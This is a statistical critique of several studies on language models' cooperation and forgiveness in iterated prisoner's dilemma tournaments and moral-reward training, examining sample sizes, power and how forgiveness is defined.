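| Models are unforgiving (Akata and colleagues) or forgiving (*Nicer Than Humans*) | Thousands of visits in the second study | Both can be true | Different states and opponents, and real differences |
| Gemini 3 models hold grudges and Claude models don't (Affonso) | Roughly 500 visits for some models | Not shown | Merged states and sampling noise |

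### Seven tournaments, each run once

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, language models and scripted strategies played one another in pairs. After each of five phases, strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies and weak ones lost them. After each round, a game ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated. The language models made 31,949 moves in total, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and they report the cooperation rate in each state without the number of visits to that state.

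These are their rates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Chance that the game ends each round | GPT-4o mini after CD | GPT-4o mini after DC | Gemini after CD | Gemini after DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| 75% | 16.7% | no visits | 0% | 0% |
| 10%, with a random player added back each phase | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% |

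According to Payne and Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's strategy in the 75% condition "collapses into pure, unconditional cooperation". Yet the table gives a cooperation rate of 16.7% after CD, where the model cooperated and its opponent defected. They also mention that the model retaliated five times in that state, which implies one cooperation in six visits, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.4% to 64%. The estimate lies between the rates in the longer games, 15.5% and 18.5%, so there is no sign that the model became more forgiving.

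The figure of six visits is an inference, but the list of players supports it. GPT-4o mini had two copies in each of the first two phases and then died out, so it played 92 games, counting a game between its two copies twice. About 23 of those should have reached a second round. In roughly seven of the 23, the opponent would have opened with a defection, putting GPT-4o mini in CD if it had cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros name a public GitHub archive for their move-by-move results, and a count from those files would show the actual number of visits.

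The published total of 194 decisions is probably also wrong. Five defections in 194 decisions would give a cooperation rate of 97.4%, but the reported rate is 95.7%. A total of about 116 decisions would give the reported rate, and 92 games averaging 1.33 rounds should produce about 123. The inferred six visits don't depend on this total.

GPT-4o mini's overall cooperation rose from 87.1% in the 25% condition to 95.7% in the 75% condition, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the opposite of Gemini's response. Shorter games would produce that rise even if the model's strategy stayed the same. When three quarters of games end after one round, about three quarters of all decisions are opening moves. If GPT-4o mini always opened with cooperation and otherwise kept its rates from the 25% condition, it would cooperate in about 95% of decisions.

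### One more forgiving reply would have erased Gemini's drop

Payne and Alloui-Cros also interpret the fall in Gemini's cooperation after CD, from 3.4% to 1.7%, as a sign that it becomes more ruthless when the future matters less. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power requires about 1,350 visits to CD in each condition. The two language models together made only 1,729 moves in the whole 25% tournament, including opening moves and visits to the other three states.

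The number of times Gemini reached CD can be estimated. The population never changed in that tournament, so Gemini played each scripted strategy 20 times. If it opened with cooperation, it would reach CD about 15 times against suspicious tit-for-tat, 12 times against the random player, and 11 times against each of two strategies that cooperate first and defect second, for a total of about 50 visits. A rate that rounds to 1.7% requires at least 58 visits if Gemini cooperated once, and at least 115 if it cooperated twice. Gemini therefore most likely cooperated once in 58 to 60 visits. With 59 visits, one more cooperation would have raised the rate to 3.4%, the same as in the longer games.

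The corresponding rise for GPT-4o mini, from 15.5% to 18.5%, would take about 2,450 visits per condition to detect. Its change after DC, from 33.3% to 55.9%, would take only about 72. But the overall cooperation rate implies that GPT-4o mini defected roughly 110 times in the 25% tournament, and the game would have ended before its next move after about a quarter of those defections. DC and DD together therefore had at most about 84 visits, so DC alone probably had fewer than the 72 needed.

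Game theory predicts no change between these two conditions. A lone defection earns 5 points, so a self-interested player should keep cooperating with tit-for-tat if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. That chance is 90% in one condition and 75% in the other. Such a player should switch to defection only in the third condition, where the chance is 25%.

Gemini's overall cooperation rate was 85.2% and 76.8% in the two longer conditions but 2.2% in the shortest. The population figures imply that Gemini made about 1,080 opening moves in the shortest condition, so sampling noise can't explain a gap this large. The result is good evidence that Gemini responds to the expected length of the game, as a far-sighted player seeking its own payoff would.

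Even this result rests on few observations in some states. Because Gemini's cooperation rate was zero after every previous outcome, all of its 30 or so cooperative moves must have been opening moves. About a quarter of those games would have continued, so Gemini would have reached CC and CD roughly eight times combined. The claim that Gemini defects unconditionally is well supported for openings and for play after its own defections, but hardly tested after its own cooperation.

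GPT-4o mini's openings are harder to interpret. A player that understood the 75% condition and wanted only points would not have kept opening with cooperation. A utilitarian player might cooperate at the start, but it would not have retaliated on five of six visits to CD, or on more than 80% of visits in the two longer conditions. The model may value mutual cooperation, follow something like tit-for-tat, or reason badly about the game's length. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance of the game ending and then cooperated to build trust. Gemini made a related error in one game when it calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated.

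### Who wins a tournament

Running each condition once is a more serious problem for claims about which model does best. Copies in the same tournament face the same changing population, so early luck can affect every later phase. A complete tournament therefore provides only one observation of the final population.

In the 10% condition, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that cooperation was beneficial. The models' average scores were 2.803 and 2.793 points per move, a difference of 0.01. If a move's score has a standard deviation of one point, then even treating all moves as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, three times the difference itself.

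When Payne and Alloui-Cros reran the 10% condition with a random player added back in each phase, Gemini finished with three copies and GPT-4o mini with two. They credit Gemini's flexibility in a noisy environment. They may be right, but with only one tournament in each condition, luck explains the result just as well. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, a larger study of this kind with 12 language models and 16 other players, also varies temperature and memory. This can show whether a result depends on those settings, but measuring how much the winner varies by chance requires repeated tournaments.

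### Five training runs and a random opponent

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model keeps a moral strategy after training. For each reward, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with five random seeds. Each trained model then played ten episodes of five moves against an opponent that chose at random. Every episode began from a random state, so all 50 moves in a run count as visits, for a total of 250 per reward.

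The number of visits to each state depends on the model's strategy. If the four starting states are equally likely, the expected numbers per run are:

| Model's strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 22.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Always defects | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

An always-cooperating model can reach mutual defection (DD) only as a starting state. Each run has a 5.6% chance of not including DD at all, and all five runs together give about 12.5 visits, which is too few for a useful estimate of how the model responds to it.

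Tennant and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping moves only by the opponent's last action. Any strategy then gets about 25 visits per run after a defection, or 125 per reward. But the mix of states within each group depends on the strategy. For an always-cooperating model, 90% of the visits after a defection are to CD, compared with 50% for tit-for-tat.

The two moral rewards led to clearly different play in the tests. Models with the utilitarian reward cooperated almost always, whatever the opponent had done. Models with the deontological reward almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, but mostly defected after the opponent defected. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 125 replies on each side.

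This difference is less certain to recur in new training runs, because there are only five runs per reward. If all five utilitarian runs were more forgiving than all five deontological ones, an exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%. The utilitarian average is near 100%, so every utilitarian run must have been forgiving, but the deontological runs "mostly defected" only on average, so some of them may not have retaliated. A subtler difference would be hard to detect, because comparing five runs with five has 80% power only if the true gap is about two between-run standard deviations, or 40 points if the standard deviation is 20 points.

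In about one in six early runs, the model never learned to produce a valid move. Tennant and colleagues excluded these runs, so their results describe only what the training produces when the model learns to make valid moves.

Models trained with the reward that combined a player's own payoff with the deontological penalty cooperated and defected about equally often during training, averaged across the five runs. Each model may have mixed its moves, or some may have mostly cooperated while others mostly defected. A rate for each run would show which happened.

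### What the utilitarian reward actually taught

The difference after defection doesn't show that one group of models learned to follow a rule and the other to maximise the joint payoff. The deontological reward permits retaliation but doesn't require it. During training against tit-for-tat, the same models came to prefer cooperation in general, so they were more forgiving in training than in testing.

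Nor does obeying the deontological rule identify a deontological model, since the utilitarian models broke it just as rarely.

A better test is a game in which cooperation lowers the joint payoff. Tennant and colleagues included one, Iterated Defective Coordination. Each player gets 1 point if both choose the action labelled "cooperate", 4 points if both choose "defect", and nothing if their choices differ. Against a random opponent, cooperating produces an average joint payoff of 1 point per round and defecting produces 4, so a utilitarian should always defect.

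The models trained on the utilitarian reward almost always cooperated instead. With 50 decisions in each of five runs, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted 0% and the observed rate near 100%. Although all five runs behaved alike, up to 52% of future runs could still behave differently (the 95% upper limit for zero out of five). But the five runs show that the utilitarian reward doesn't reliably produce a model that seeks the highest joint payoff.

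The other four games could not have shown this. Against a random opponent, cooperation gives the higher expected joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Both actions give the same expected joint payoff in Bach or Stravinsky, where the players gain only by making the same choice.

The models may not even have learned to cooperate as such. In one test, Tennant and colleagues kept the two action names from training but swapped their meanings. Models trained on their own payoff then looked highly moral, because they still chose the name that had meant "defect". In another test, with new names, reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table made these models more cooperative than the morally trained ones. The other three orders of the table produced broadly similar results. If the tests had used any one wording alone, the model's values would have seemed clear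 from the 250 decisions.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study of similar training, found better transfer from a different kind of game. Training a model on numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. The improvement appeared only with repeated public-goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the complexity of the environment matched the model's ability.

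This fits the failure in Defective Coordination, because the earlier models had trained only on a two-player game of reciprocity. But the 35% is the largest reduction, so it may well be an overestimate. To show that one type of game works better than the other, researchers also need to compare the two directly, with several training runs of each.

### Forgiveness means different things in different studies

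Akata and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, called GPT-4 unforgiving because it did not cooperate again after a single defection by its opponent. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates, a model that retaliates visits CD once and then stays in DC for as long as it keeps defecting. Most of the evidence from such a game therefore concerns DC, where the opponent is cooperating again.

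Other researchers measure forgiveness in different states:

| Study | Evidence of forgiveness | States involved |
|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Cooperating again after one defection | CD once, then DC |
| *Nicer Than Humans* | Cooperating again after a defection, with a penalty for each refusal once the opponent has returned to cooperation | CD, DD and DC |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Cooperating right after being exploited | CD |
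| Affonso | Cooperating right after any defection by the opponent | CD and DD |

Studies that define forgiveness differently could disagree about tit-for-tat even with unlimited data. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the strategy forgiving because it cooperates again as soon as the opponent does, but it scores zero on their own measure, the cooperation rate after CD. It also scores zero on Affonso's measure, yet it would appear fully forgiving in an experiment with a single defection.

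Low power is unlikely to explain the results in *Nicer Than Humans*. Each of its three models played 100 games of 100 rounds against each type of opponent. That gives 9,900 state visits per condition, since the first round of each game has no previous round. The opponents defected at a fixed rate regardless of the model's moves. At a rate of 20%, about 1,980 visits would follow an opponent's defection. Even if each game counted as only one independent observation, the margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about ten percentage points.

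Llama 2's play looked most like grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, when its opponent defected often, and most like unconditional cooperation when the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. A researcher could therefore truthfully describe Llama 2 as either forgiving or unforgiving, depending on which opponent they chose.

The models also differed in how readily they forgave. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds against one that never did. That opponent never put Llama 3 in CD or DD, so the high cooperation rate doesn't show whether it forgives. Against opponents that rarely defected, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave much more readily than Llama 3. With this many games, that difference is almost certainly real, at least for the prompt in the study.

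GPT-4's refusal to forgive disappeared when the prompt mentioned possible mistakes, but the original result need not have been due to chance. GPT-4o likewise never cooperated after DC in Pal and colleagues' constructed histories. Both findings can accurately describe how a model behaves under a particular prompt without showing that it has a general objective of punishing defectors.

### Grudges that the data cannot show

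Affonso sorts 25 models into types by how often they cooperate after an opponent cooperates and after it defects. "Strict reciprocators" supposedly cooperate after 4% to 9% of defections, and "grudge-holders" after less than 3%.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
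| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

GPT-4.1 is classed as a reciprocator even though it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, so the types don't match the boundary meant to separate them. Some differences are also too small to detect reliably with the study's data. Distinguishing Claude Opus 4.6's forgiveness rate of 4.5% from Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8% with 80% power would take about 1,900 visits after a defection for each model. The smallest samples in the study contain 56 trials of cooperation games, or about 504 visits across all states at ten rounds per trial.

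A larger sample would not be enough to support the claim about grudges. Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger because they hardly ever cooperate after the opponent defects, but tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ in state DC, where the model has defected and the opponent has returned to cooperation. Affonso's measure combines DC with mutual cooperation (CC), which occurs much more often and obscures the behavior in DC that could identify a grudge. Anyone with the public dataset could calculate the DC rate separately.

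Two studies report very different rates of forgiveness for Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after CD 62.6% of the time in the last of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, and they called it the most forgiving of their models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of defections in Affonso's games. The gap is far too large to be sampling error. It could come from the different models, opponents and payoffs, from one study using random endings and the other a fixed length, or from Affonso's figure including DD as well as CD.

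Detecting Claude's lead over GPT-4o mini in that tournament (62.6% against 47.3%) would take about 162 visits to CD per model. GPT-4o mini's overall defection rate implies that it had at most about 300. The tournament may therefore have been large enough to establish which model has the higher rate, but the published rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Affonso also suggests that cooperation increases with capability among Claude models, because the two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger ones about 70%. However, the Haiku models played against both scripted strategies and other language models, while the larger models played only against scripted strategies. A model with Claude Opus 4.6's two conditional rates would cooperate 71% of the time if its opponents cooperated in 75% of rounds, and 40% of the time if they cooperated in 40% of rounds. These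 opponent rates are invented, but if the two groups' opponents differed this much, the same strategy could produce the whole gap.

### How the authors could defend their conclusions

Many of these studies' main findings are very large, which is the best defence of them. Ten independent observations in each group are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 10%. Gemini's switch to defection in very short games and the utilitarian models' cooperation in Defective Coordination both easily meet that standard. Wide intervals around the smaller differences don't weaken either result.

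Affonso acknowledges that one trial per condition limits the precision of each large model's estimate, but says the direction of the effects is clear. The final round of the ten-round games supports him. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. With about 56 games each, the interval for Claude would run from roughly 43% to 70%, and the upper limit for Gemini would be about 6%.

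That difference also helps distinguish objectives. An opponent cannot reward cooperation after the final round, so a player seeking only its own points should defect in that round, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, though he adds that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

Claude Opus 4.6 forgave only 4.5% of defections across all the cooperation games, whereas a utilitarian would usually forgive them in the standard version of the game. It cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, which is what its usual rates after cooperation and defection would produce if its opponents had cooperated in about 59% of the next-to-last rounds. Its behaviour therefore looks like reciprocity that continues through the last round, which fits either tit-for-tat or self-interest combined with a rule against betraying cooperators. This conclusion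 is tentative because the pooled games include versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which a utilitarian would sometimes defect or be indifferent.

A pattern that recurs across conditions can be convincing even when each estimate is noisy. GPT-4o mini cooperated more often than Gemini after CD in all five tournaments that included both. If the two models were equally forgiving, the probability that the same one would come out ahead every time would be 1 in 16. Some individual gaps are also large enough to count as evidence. In the 25% condition, GPT-4o mini cooperated 18.5% of the time and Gemini 1.7%. Detecting that difference takes about 47 visits per model, and the estimated number of visits is slightly higher. The two models therefore probably differ in forgiveness, even though neither model's change between the 10% and 25% conditions is established.

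However, all five tournaments used the same wording, and Ye and colleagues' audit showed how much a prompt's format can matter. Affonso's design is stronger here because it randomises the names of the actions and the order in which they appear, though it doesn't vary the rest of the description.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue from the explanations that the models wrote before each move. In a sample of these, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations from the 75% condition, which supports the view that it defected because of the game's length. The comparison with GPT-4o mini is weaker because it uses only ten explanations, three of which mentioned length. The interval around that 30% runs from 7% to 65%, which is too wide to confirm their claim that GPT-4o mini paid less attention to the future as games got shorter.

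One of their results comes from a small sample, but the effect is too large to dismiss. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2% of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent's thinking, and never when it didn't. The published percentages imply 96 retaliations in 126 cases and none in 23. The upper 95% confidence limit for the second rate is about 15%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that thinking about the opponent leads the model to retaliate. But if the model had already selected retaliation, its explanation would naturally mention the opponent's defection, and one of the two language models that classified the explanations counted such remarks as discussing the opponent's thinking. Coding more explanations would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't show whether the thinking about the opponent came before the choice to retaliate. An experimenter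 could test the causal claim by giving the model the same constructed histories and having it choose with and without writing an explanation.
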